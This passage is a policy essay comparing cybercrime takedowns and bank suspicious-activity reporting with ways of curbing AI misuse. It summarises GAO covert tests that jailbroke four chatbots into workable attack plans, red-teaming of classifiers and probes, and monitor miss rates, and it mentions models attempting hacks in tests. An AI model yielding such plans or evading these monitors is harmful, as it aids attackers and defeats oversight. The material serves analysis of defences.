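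Warnings to customers seem more promising. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts telling British users who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets kept rising. Growth resumed a few months after the campaign ended. This evidence comes from a single comparison between two countries, and later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

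Police still use the approach. In April 2026 European police emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop buying attacks, according to a list of news reports compiled by Aviatrix, a network-security company.

Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked because many newcomers believed that using a booter was more or less legal. Some people who misuse AI, such as teenagers who make sexual images of classmates, probably have similar beliefs. A provider could send the warning to the user's account without blocking anything for anyone else. The warning would have little effect on experienced extortionists, who already know that extortion is a crime.

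### Displacement to a downloaded model

When police close a booter, its customers go to other booters, and smaller ones sometimes collapse under the extra demand. People who lose access to a hosted AI model can download an open-weight one instead. Extra users don't overload it, and there is no seller for police to shut down.

This also makes the effect of a takedown harder to measure. Suppose police close a reseller with 1,000 criminal customers. If 600 give up, 300 go to another reseller and 100 download a model, misuse falls by 60%. If only 200 give up, 300 go to another reseller and 500 download a model, it falls by 20%. In both cases, providers see 300 of the customers and could conclude that misuse has fallen by 70%. Researchers could avoid this mistake with booters because their decoys recorded attacks regardless of who sold them. Nothing comparable exists for fraud or propaganda written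 with a model.

Some cybercrime tools have also spread beyond their makers' control. Mirai is malware that takes over poorly protected devices and uses them for denial-of-service attacks. One of its creators published the source code in September 2016, and three weeks later a network of Mirai-infected devices disrupted Twitter, Netflix and PayPal. Courts sentenced Mirai's creators in 2018, but this could not undo the code's release.

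LockBit lost control of its software too. In September 2022 somebody leaked the program that affiliates used to build their ransomware, and outsiders began using it. The 2024 police operation shut down LockBit's servers but could not remove those copies. The decryption keys that police recovered were also unlikely to help the outsiders' victims, because the outsiders didn't need LockBit to hold their keys.

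Police could delete Emotet from infected computers because they had seized the servers that those computers regularly contacted for instructions. An open-weight model can run without contacting a server, so seizing a server gives police no way to delete copies of the model.

Criminals who use a downloaded model may still depend on things that police can seize. An extortionist needs somewhere to publish stolen data and a way to collect money. A teenager could ask an offline model to write software for a denial-of-service attack, but would still need enough machines to send the traffic.

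However, the model does supply some of the skill. Vu and colleagues would consider it a success if police turned these attacks from a mass market into a problem of skilled individuals. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the same study, states a similar hope that booters will be left to a smaller group of committed criminals. That goal depends on casual customers being unable to do much without a booter. The more a model can do for someone with no technical skill, the less closing the shops will achieve, especially for crimes that need little equipment.

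## What mandatory reporting achieved against money laundering

Governments make private companies do much of the work of detecting financial crime. Banks must monitor their customers and report suspicious ones to the state, even if nobody is investigating them. A similar duty on AI providers would make detecting misuse depend less on a company's goodwill. Banks have had this duty for decades, so there is much more evidence about how it works for them than for AI providers.

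### From a bank's alert to a detective

Money laundering means moving criminal money so that it looks legitimate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes the American rules in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). When someone opens an account, the bank collects at least their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verifies their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies a senior manager and anyone who owns 25% or more of it. The bank then works out what kind of activity to expect from the customer.

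After that, the bank monitors the account. If a florist who normally deposits $3,000 a week deposited $9,500 in cash four days in a row, the bank's software would raise an alert. Employees review the alerts and dismiss most of them. The bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rules, or that the transactions have no lawful purpose.

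The bank's suspicious activity report (SAR) goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which stores it in a database that police agencies can search. The bank must not tell the customer about it. Even prosecutors may not know that a case relied on a SAR, because investigators often use the report to find a bank account and then pass on only the account records.

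Banks must also report every customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks suspicious. These currency transaction reports go into the same database and outnumber SARs by more than four to one.

An American SAR does not delay the payment, but in Britain a bank that moves money it suspects is criminal can commit an offence unless it first reports its suspicion and gets consent from the NCA. The agency has seven working days to answer, and the bank may treat silence as consent. If the agency refuses, the bank must hold the money for another 31 days while police seek a court order to freeze it, and a court can extend that period. Decisions take 2.8 days on average, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

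AMLP Forum's *UKFIU publishes March 2025 SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) describes a case in which a bank wanted to drop a business customer that moved £10 million a year, including a £50,000 transfer linked to fraud. The agency refused consent and passed the case to police, who uncovered a larger fraud network. If the bank had closed the account and returned the money, police would probably have lost both the money and the lead.

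### How many reports do police use?

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. British firms filed 866,616 SARs in 2024–25, about 85% of them from banks, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). SAR totals count suspicions rather than crimes, and one customer can appear in many reports.

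Estimates of how many reports police use vary enormously. GAO relied on FinCEN's system, which records when an officer views or downloads a report. Europol, the EU's police agency, collected figures from European countries for a 2017 study. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. Its members pay for the reporting system and want it to cost less, so they benefit if the reports look useless.

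| What the figure measures | Share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| American SARs that law enforcement had reviewed by December 2019 (GAO) | At least 60% | Whether the review led to anything |
| European reports that authorities investigated further (Europol) | About 10% | How the investigations ended |
| American SARs that led police to ask the bank for more, 2017 (Bank Policy Institute) | 4% at the median bank | Reports that police used without contacting the bank |
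| US tax agency's criminal investigations that began with a financial report, 2025 (FinCEN) | 11.7% | Reports that helped later in a case |

All four figures can be correct. An officer may open a SAR, see nothing of interest and close it, so it counts towards the 60% but not the 4%. Another officer may learn everything they need from the report and so never contact the bank. The last figure is a share of investigations, while the others are shares of reports.

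Banks also review many alerts for each report they file. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs. If police followed up 4% of those SARs, every 10,000 alerts led to about 400 reports and 16 follow-up inquiries.

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, draws a harsher conclusion from FinCEN's figures. It estimates that the whole reporting system started only about 275 of the tax agency's criminal investigations in 2025. But about 275 began with a SAR, and counting the other reports raises the total to about 308. The paper also compares one agency's investigations with every report filed. Still, 275 investigations from 4.8 million SARs is one for every 17,500, and FinCEN doesn't publish how many FBI investigations began with a report.

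### Reports that help with someone else's case

Defenders of the system reply that most reports are useful later, when police already have a suspect. The tax agency's figures fit this. In 2025, 11.7% of its new investigations began with a financial report, but 88.6% had at least one about the main suspect. However, a report's existence doesn't prove that it helped, and 66.8% of the investigations had a currency transaction report, which almost anyone who handles a lot of cash will have.

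GAO's survey of six federal agencies is better evidence. GAO estimated that 72% of staff who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used the reports, and that 92% of those users had at least occasionally found additional information about a suspect in them. The FBI also runs software over every report. Each month it checks the database against its open cases and emails any matches to the agents in charge. An agent who knows of one bank account can learn that the suspect has four others this way.

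Anthony argues that police who already have a suspect can get a warrant. He recounts that a former FinCEN director was delighted to learn that the FBI used the reported data, then heard that it was a good source of verified names and addresses. But a detective needs to know which bank to serve with a warrant, and American law provides another way to find out, called a 314(a) request. Police who reasonably suspect someone of terrorism or money laundering can have FinCEN ask thousands of financial institutions whether they hold an account for that person, and the institutions have 14 days to report matches. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 such requests covered 6,883 suspects and produced 64,259 matches, or about nine per suspect.

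These requests weaken the argument for storing millions of reports in case a name comes up later. The better argument for the database is that it can reveal patterns that no single bank sees. In August 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports about suspected human smuggling. Money-transfer firms and similar businesses had filed about 97% of them, and the number of reports fell by 62% in 2025. An agency that only asked about known suspects would have missed these patterns, although the number of reports can change with what firms look for as well as with crime itself.

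There isn't enough data on results to settle how much mandatory reporting achieved. According to GAO, agencies largely don't track whether the reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which kinds to send. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no complete, government-wide figures on the outcomes of investigations into criminal finance. About 90% of the users who answered FinCEN's survey for 2025 found the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that too few people responded to make this reliable. Users also get the data for free, so they are unlikely to complain about having too much of it.

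### How much criminal money the state recovers

Europol estimated in 2016 that EU countries permanently confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. That figure includes money that police found by any means, so banks' reports accounted for only part of it. The estimate is rough, since nobody knows how much criminals earn, but even if the real share were several times higher, criminals would still have kept nearly all their profits.

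The British consent procedure has a more direct link to recovered money. Banks and other firms made 57,666 requests in 2024–25, which led authorities to deny suspects a record £382.6 million. That averages about £6,600 per request, although most requests lead to no freeze. The suspects lost access to this money, but a court may later return it.

In 2023 Britain raised to £1,000 the minimum amount of suspicious money that banks need consent to handle. Banks made fewer requests, but the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* found no marked effect on the amount of money denied, and refusals rose significantly. The small cases had apparently taken up officials' time and contributed very little to the total.

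An American programme that begins with a known theft recovers a much larger share. When a fraud victim reports that money has gone abroad, FinCEN can ask its foreign counterparts to freeze it, and nobody has to work out whether the payment was suspicious. Victims reported $362.6 million to the programme in fiscal 2025. The foreign partners froze half of it and had returned $95.5 million by the end of the year.

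Besides recovering criminal money, bank monitoring is meant to make laundering harder and more expensive, which may lead some people to give up crimes that are no longer profitable. *Money Laundering* (2006), a review of the research, found weak evidence that the system had no major effect on crime, and only anecdotes about its effect on launderers' prices. It also found that the rules help investigations.

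### Why more reports can tell the state less

Banks face large fines for missing launderers and no fine for reporting innocent customers. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) uses a mathematical model to show how this can make the reports worthless.

In the model, a bank can pay to monitor its transactions, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether each one is laundering, and then decides which to report. Police see only whether the bank filed a report, and choose how hard to investigate. If they discover laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank.

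Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, 100 of which are laundering, and its monitoring classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It flags 90 transfers by launderers and 990 by honest customers. If the bank reports only these 1,080, one report in 12 is right, and police who thoroughly investigate them all catch 90 launderers.

The other 8,920 transfers look ordinary, but ten of them are laundering. Suppose police have a 5% chance of discovering an unreported case by other means. Each of these transfers then has a 10 ÷ 8,920 × 5% chance, or one in 17,840, of leading to a fine. If a report costs $50, the bank will not report them as long as the fine is below 17,840 × $50, or $892,000.

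If the government raises the fine to $1 million, the bank saves money by reporting all 10,000 transfers. One in 100 reports then involves a launderer, which is no better than choosing transfers at random. If police can still investigate only 1,080 reports, they catch about 11 launderers instead of 90.

Fines that are too low also fail, because the bank then stops monitoring. If monitoring costs $1 per transfer, the fine in this example has to be at least about $14,000. Takáts therefore recommends moderate fines, plus a fee for each report if moderate fines aren't enough. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, and each bank would still have a reason to file fewer reports.

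The model has two surprising results. First, cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software cuts the cost of a report from $50 to $1, the fine above which the bank reports everything falls from $892,000 to $17,840. Second, fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because police work harder on those crimes and so discover more of the cases that a bank failed to report. With reports at $50, if the chance of discovery doubled to 10%, the threshold would fall from $892,000 to $446,000.

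### Did banks cry wolf?

American banks filed many more suspicious activity reports as fines rose. Filings from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Takáts considers this consistent with the model, but there are other explanations. For example, American investigators had to spend much more of their time on terrorism after September 2001.

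*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that in most countries, but not in the Netherlands, the number of reports rose while the quality of the information fell. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared changes in reporting at Italian banks that inspectors had visited with changes at other Italian banks. Inspections led to more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful reports, at least at the levels Italian banks faced.

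The model also understates how informative reports are. A real SAR includes a written explanation, and the FBI's software can search all SARs, so police don't have to choose at random when there are many. AI models could help further by ranking reports, although they could also help banks write many more. Better software therefore reduces the harm over-reporting does to investigations, but not the harm it does to privacy.

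Fines have meanwhile become much larger. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs came to $35 million in 2004. Its penalties in fiscal 2025 exceeded $1.3 billion, nearly all from one case against TD Bank, whose poor monitoring let launderers move hundreds of millions of dollars through it. Such penalties give banks good reason to monitor better and to report anything doubtful.

### What honest customers pay

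Anthony cites an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions that American financial institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance. The company sells compliance software and benefits if compliance looks expensive. GAO obtained 2018 costs directly from 11 banks. These ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million, and came to about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1% at the three largest.

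The time each SAR takes is also disputed. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that a Bank Policy Institute survey put the average at 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. At that rate, 4.8 million reports would occupy about 51,000 full-time staff, compared with about 5,000 under FinCEN's estimate. The true figure is probably in between, because FinCEN doesn't count all the work done before filling in the form, while the large banks in the survey probably handle more complicated cases than a money-transfer shop does.

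These costs give banks a reason to close accounts. A report that takes 21 hours at $50 an hour costs the bank more than $1,000. After one report, a small customer whose account earns the bank $200 a year is no longer worth keeping, even if the bank thinks they are probably innocent. The bank can't reveal that it filed a SAR, so the customer may get no explanation and have no chance to correct a mistake. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The figures do not show how many of these customers were criminals.

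Closing an account can also hurt an investigation by alerting the suspect. American police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so that they can watch it.

American firms sent FinCEN 28.7 million reports of all kinds in fiscal 2025, and most concern people who will never be charged. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that police had used FinCEN's search system to open only about 5.4% of the currency reports filed between 2014 and 2023. The $10,000 threshold for filing one dates from 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of these reports by at least 90%.

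Staff at 464 agencies can search the database through FinCEN's tool, but they made only 2.5 million of the 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. Federal agencies with their own integrated access made the rest. These agencies must keep logs, but GAO found that FinCEN does not track how they use the data they download. In February 2026 the Treasury's inspector general criticised FinCEN's public privacy notice, its agreements with the agencies that use the data, and how it manages bulk access, according to Orrick's *Treasury's OIG reports on FinCEN BSA data management compliance* (2026).

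The reports have also leaked. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 SARs that a FinCEN official had given to a reporter. The reports covered about $2 trillion in transactions, and the stories showed that large banks kept moving money for customers they had reported. The leak exposed an important weakness in the system, but it also gave journalists around the world banks' unproven suspicions about named people.

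### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried to reduce the burden. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from a new duty to report who owns them. In October 2025 it and the banking regulators told banks that a transaction just below $10,000 is not by itself a reason to file a SAR, and that they do not need to document each decision not to file. This guidance slightly reduces the pressure to report defensively, but it came too late to affect the number of SARs filed in fiscal 2025. FinCEN claims $10 billion in savings from deregulation, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026).

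In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to stop banks from closing accounts because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business. The order did not lift the secrecy around SARs, so a customer whose bank closed their account on suspicion of crime still can't find out why.

In October 2025, some Republican senators proposed raising the threshold to $10,000 for banks' suspicious activity reports (SARs) and to $30,000 for currency reports. A 2020 GAO study found that doubling both thresholds would have cut SARs by 21% and currency reports by 65%. Police told GAO they would lose intelligence. Britain's experience with its consent threshold suggests they might lose less than they fear, although a small payment can matter a great deal in a terrorism case.

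### Could AI providers report like banks?

A payment can itself be the crime that police are looking for. What a user types to a chatbot usually isn't, and this is the main reason for caution about copying the banks' duty. There are other differences too:

| | Bank | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the customer | Verified identity and expected activity | Often little more than an email address and a payment card |
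| Minimum for a report | $5,000 for a SAR | No obvious equivalent for words |
| Time to intervene | Days, if the law lets the bank hold a payment | Seconds, before the answer arrives |
| Ways around the system | Cash and informal transfer networks | Other providers and open-weight models |

A provider's position is more like a bank's when a user has AI agents do the work, because the agents' output can be part of the crime itself, such as commands to break into a company's network or a ransom note that names the victim. A reporting duty could begin with these cases and with the use of stolen keys. That would leave out most of the ambiguous conversations that make police referrals about violence so hard to judge.

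A broad reporting duty would produce far more reports than providers make now. American firms file about 14 suspicious activity reports (SARs) a year for every 1,000 residents. At that rate, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would generate about 17 million reports a year, whereas OpenAI currently makes a few hundred referrals a quarter. Heavy penalties for missed attackers would push providers towards the larger number, and software can write each report for almost nothing. By Takáts's reasoning, heavy penalties and very low reporting costs are close to the worst combination.

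American law also treats bank records differently from chats. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that people have no Fourth Amendment interest in records held by their bank, so Congress can require banks to monitor accounts without putting prosecutions at risk, as compulsory scanning of chats would.

The 314(a) request is probably the feature most worth copying. Police with credible evidence against a named person could ask all the large providers whether that person has an account, then get a warrant for the conversations. Providers would not have to judge anyone's intentions, and other users' chats would stay private. Providers would have to answer faster than banks, which have 14 days, since an automated attack can be over in three hours. The requests would also miss people who use false names, unless police could search by payment details or internet addresses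 too.

The British consent procedure would work badly for chats. A provider that held back an answer for 2.8 days while police considered the request would in effect be refusing it, and honest users would go elsewhere. The procedure fits orders for synthetic DNA much better, because a laboratory can usually wait three days for a delivery and the seller could hold a worrying order while officials check the buyer.

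A reporting law for LLM providers would need narrower secrecy rules than banking law has. Police may need a provider to keep quiet about a report while they investigate, but most banned users will never be under investigation. A provider could tell those users which rule they broke and let them appeal. If it reported someone, it could delay the explanation for a fixed period instead of withholding it forever. The law could also require police to delete reports after a few years if they led to no further action, which would limit how much could be searched or leaked.

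A reporting duty on a few companies could still reach many users. In banking, the ten largest filers sent about 45% of all suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), and the hosting of leading AI models is probably more concentrated. But a launderer who avoids banks has to move cash or find someone willing to transfer the money informally, often at a high price. Someone who switches to an open-weight model gives up much less, so a reporting duty would probably push more criminals beyond monitoring in AI than it has in banking.

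In January 2021, after American banks had been filing SARs for 25 years, Congress passed a law requiring the Justice Department to report on how useful the SARs were. By then the agencies had few records to base an answer on. A reporting law for AI providers could require police to record from the start what happened after each report, and it could expire unless the results justified renewing it.

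## Safeguards built into the model: the GAO's covert tests

AI providers ban or report users after a conversation looks suspicious, much as banks report customers after a suspicious payment. By then the model has usually answered. A model-level restriction can block the answer itself, including help that police would have heard about too late. In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the congressional audit agency that also studied banks' reports, tested the restrictions on four popular chatbots and got past them every time.

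### How the safeguards work

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further on example requests paired with good replies, including refusals. The model then declines similar requests too, without a written rule for each one. An unusual request may not resemble the training examples closely enough to trigger a refusal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this layer of defence "brittle" and treats an external monitor as a necessary second layer.

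Classifiers are the most common external monitors. One may check the user's request before the model gets it, and another may check the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway if necessary. The provider can update a classifier in days without retraining the model.

Probes are also classifiers, but they examine the model's internal activity instead of its words. For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe is a small program trained to detect patterns in the activations that accompany harmful requests. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation.

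Developers can also remove documents about making viruses more dangerous from the training data, so that the model learns much less about the subject.

Finally, a developer can withhold a model from release. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The company gave access to a limited group of organizations, many of which maintain widely used software, so they could fix flaws first.

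### Four chatbots and two plots

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used chatbots at the time. After consulting experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's summary of the work, says the investigators posed as ordinary subscribers who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts from published sources, which failed on all four chatbots, and then improvised. They planned to stop once a chatbot had given them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

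The investigators got around the safeguards of all four chatbots, each in less than 12 hours, using techniques that GAO calls common. Each chatbot had activated at least one safeguard, such as refusing a request, deleting text or suspending an account. All four suggested a method and specific places to attack.

GAO then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, without building or attacking anything. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that some plans contained mistakes about the places they described. GAO still judged that somebody could probably carry out each plan, though traffic, weather or the police might make the attack fail.

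GAO says the chatbots turned existing information into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If so, police may have less chance to detect a plot, because relatives have less time to become worried and informants have less time to hear about it. But all four tests used chatbots, so the figure of weeks or months without them is an estimate.

The companies did not dispute the main finding. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's results. Google replied that the tests used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. ABC News reports in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) that all four companies told GAO they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring.

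According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and found three, less than 1%, that fell short of its current policy. This is compatible with GAO's finding that the conversation as a whole produced a usable plan, because a plotter can combine many harmless replies with a few harmful ones. A company that reports only the share of replies that broke its rules will therefore make its safeguards look better than they are.

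### What the tests left out

Investigators tested each chatbot once and did not publish which company's chatbot produced which plan, so nobody can use the results to rank the four. All four attempts succeeded. If the chance of success was the same each time, we can be 95% confident that it was at least 47%, since 0.47 to the fourth power is about 5%. The safeguards clearly fail often against people who are paid to keep trying.

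Most people who type something violent are not like that. Some would give up after the first refusal, though the tests can't show how many. A delay of several hours might matter a lot for an angry teenager but very little for a terrorist cell.

GAO did not measure whether the companies would have reported the accounts to police, which is the biggest omission for comparing restrictions with police work. One company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors. Suspending an account that late leaves the user with a finished plan, but reporting it could still let police reach the user before an attack.

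Every test set off a safeguard, so all four companies had some signal to act on. A classifier that only logged requests could have raised the same alarm. If models refused nothing, police would depend on an employee reading the log within a day and then calling the FBI. A plan to bomb a named place would probably meet OpenAI's current standard for a referral. In a future test, GAO could find out whether companies make these reports by leaving the accounts alone for a few weeks and then asking the FBI whether anyone had reported them.

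Congress may be able to ask sooner. Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who requested the tests, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

GAO's investigators tested safeguards against conventional attacks. Providers have worked harder to prevent misuse involving weapons that could kill far more people, and the best evidence that safeguards work comes from those efforts.

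In early 2025 Anthropic published results for what it calls constitutional classifiers. The company wrote a list, or constitution, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had Claude generate many examples of each kind and used them to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. In a test of 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden content, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

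People did better than the artificial attempts. Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, and 339 people tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four of them succeeded on all eight, one by using the same approach for every question. Someone who finds such an approach can share it, so a success rate of one in 339 understates the risk.

A new version followed in January 2026. A probe that uses little compute checks every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The company was testing its own product, although it paid outsiders to make the attempts.

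Government testers have found weaknesses that Anthropic missed. The company gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests models, access to its systems and documentation. Reuters reports that the testers found several ways past the safeguards, and that Anthropic says it has fixed these weaknesses. According to CyberScoop, one weakness was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching it. A provider that runs its own model can make such a repair for every user at once.

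The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. However, for biological misuse, the time they needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Seven hours would not stop a determined expert, but it would exhaust many amateurs and give the provider's staff hours of suspicious activity to notice.

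Some of the institute's better-known results indicate what the classifiers have to prevent but do not measure how often they succeed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes British tests in which models took 19 actions to try to hack outside organizations. The researchers had deliberately turned off the classifiers for computer security. The same limitation applies to the institute's tests on its simulated company network.

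### A probe for computer misuse

Blocking computer misuse is harder than blocking questions about nerve gas, because defenders and attackers use the same techniques. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, which makes a large model called Beam, describe a probe for this purpose in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026).

The team needed realistic examples of misuse, so it built an automated attacker that tried to get Beam to carry out harmful tasks. The attacker kept trying after refusals and succeeded at 84 of 100 tasks within 256 queries each. Beam's existing defences did poorly, but an account that sends up to 256 queries for one attack would be easy to notice.

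The researchers combined these conversations with real ones and examples from outside companies, about 52,000 in all. Another model divided each conversation into segments, such as a request or a command, and labelled them harmful or harmless. The researchers trained the probe on about a million labelled segments. The probe has only 350,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of Beam's. It carries a summary of the conversation from token to token, so its score depends on what came before.

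For comparison, the team had several general-purpose models read the text of each segment and score how harmful it was. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a practice set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. A text monitor running Kimi K3, a Chinese model, caught 72.7% of harmful segments.

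This comparison favours the probe in two ways. The probe had a million training examples, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. The team also left out segments that its labelling model found unclear, and those are probably the hardest cases for any monitor. The probe's advantage mostly disappeared on isolated requests, which lack the context of a longer conversation. The probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

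Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam by Gray Swan, an outside testing company. Of all the attempts, 8.27% had succeeded, and 0.56% had succeeded and also went undetected by the probe in the replay. At least one attack had succeeded for 77 of the 88 harmful goals, and for 16 of those goals the probe missed at least one successful attack. However, the attacker had never faced the probe, and a real one would adapt to it.

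The probe could be useful to an investigator. In the same figures, about 14 successful attacks set it off for every one that escaped it (7.71% against 0.56%). If a provider closed an account at the first alarm during a successful attack, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 7% chance of getting an unnoticed success first. In practice, a human would have to review the alarms before accounts were closed, because the probe also flags about one in 18 harmless security sessions. An automated attack can finish before that review happens.

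Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors raise the alarm early enough. They built about 6,200 conversations in which an AI agent works for a user, and marked where each harmful one began to go wrong and where the harm was done. They credited a monitor only if its first alarm came between those two points. The best of their 17 monitoring set-ups distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones very well overall. But when the harm built up over many ordinary-looking steps, all 17 timed their alarms badly.

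Badly timed alarms are a much bigger problem for a model-level restriction than for account-level monitoring. An early alarm blocks a user who has not done anything wrong yet, and a late one is useless for blocking, though investigators can still use it to identify the account and any victims.

### Why criminals seemed to avoid the most restricted models

Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in Anthropic's September collection involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic points to safeguards on Fable and Mythos that "greatly reduce" the models' ability to do harmful computer tasks. These safeguards may well be the main reason, but there are several others.

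The most restricted models were available to fewer people for less time. Anthropic didn't offer Mythos Preview to the public, and the Commerce Department's export-control order made Anthropic's two most advanced models unavailable for nearly three weeks in June. If these models handled 5% of Claude use in the months the collection covers, and misuse was equally common on every model, a collection of 30 cases would include none involving them about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), even if their safeguards did nothing.

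Attackers may also not have needed the stronger models. Joyce's testimony for Google suggests that weaker models serve them well, and a criminal whose software already works on Opus has little reason to pay more for Fable. Or misuse may have taken place and Anthropic missed it. The collection includes only notable cases, although Anthropic would surely have considered a successful attack with Mythos notable.

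The distillation case is less of an exception than it looks, because someone copying a model sends it huge numbers of ordinary questions, and safeguards against dangerous content would not block most of them.

Anthropic could narrow down the explanations by publishing how many accounts tried to misuse Fable and what happened next. Thousands of blocked attempts would suggest that the classifiers were preventing misuse, while very few attempts would suggest that criminals had stayed with the models they already used.

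### What honest users pay

The probe's false alarms fall mainly on security professionals. In a separate set of 3,217 harmless programming sessions, it flagged 0.56%, about a tenth of its rate for the harmless sessions in the security test. Over a month of 20 sessions, an ordinary programmer would have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, and a security professional about a 67% chance. If each alarm blocked the session, many testers would switch to a model without such a filter, possibly a Chinese one, and their employers' systems might be less safe.

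Biologists face a similar problem. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, and the January 2026 version wrongly refuses about 0.05% of them. But these refusals probably fall mostly on people who work on dangerous substances, such as vaccine researchers. If 1% of requests concerned biology and every mistaken refusal fell on one of them, Claude would wrongly refuse 5% of biology requests.

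The computing these safeguards need has fallen a lot. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic says the new version's classifier design needs about a fortieth of the computing of the design it started from. Alfano and colleagues report a loss of only 0.6% of Beam's output with 64 users at once, but this required a fifth graphics processor beyond the four running Beam, so output per processor fell by about 20%. Running the probe on one of those four instead reduced output by 4.8%, a smaller loss per processor, though users waited about a tenth of a second longer for the first word.

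Providers try to reduce mistaken refusals through trusted access, which lifts some restrictions for customers who verify their identity. Anthropic does this for security professionals who let it retain their data. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity to use its models with fewer interruptions.

Trusted access works better for a security company with a website and a legal department than for an unpaid programmer who maintains a small piece of widely used software, or a researcher whose identity document the provider does not accept, though these may be the very people whose code needs checking. It also makes some stolen keys more useful to thieves, because an approved security firm's key may come with fewer filters than an ordinary company's. Approved customers therefore need closer account-level monitoring, which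 is one reason for requiring them to let the provider keep their data.

### After the download

Most of these safeguards depend on a provider running the model. The table shows what remains of each when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

| Safeguard | On a provider's servers | On the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Stop most casual attempts | The user can remove them cheaply |
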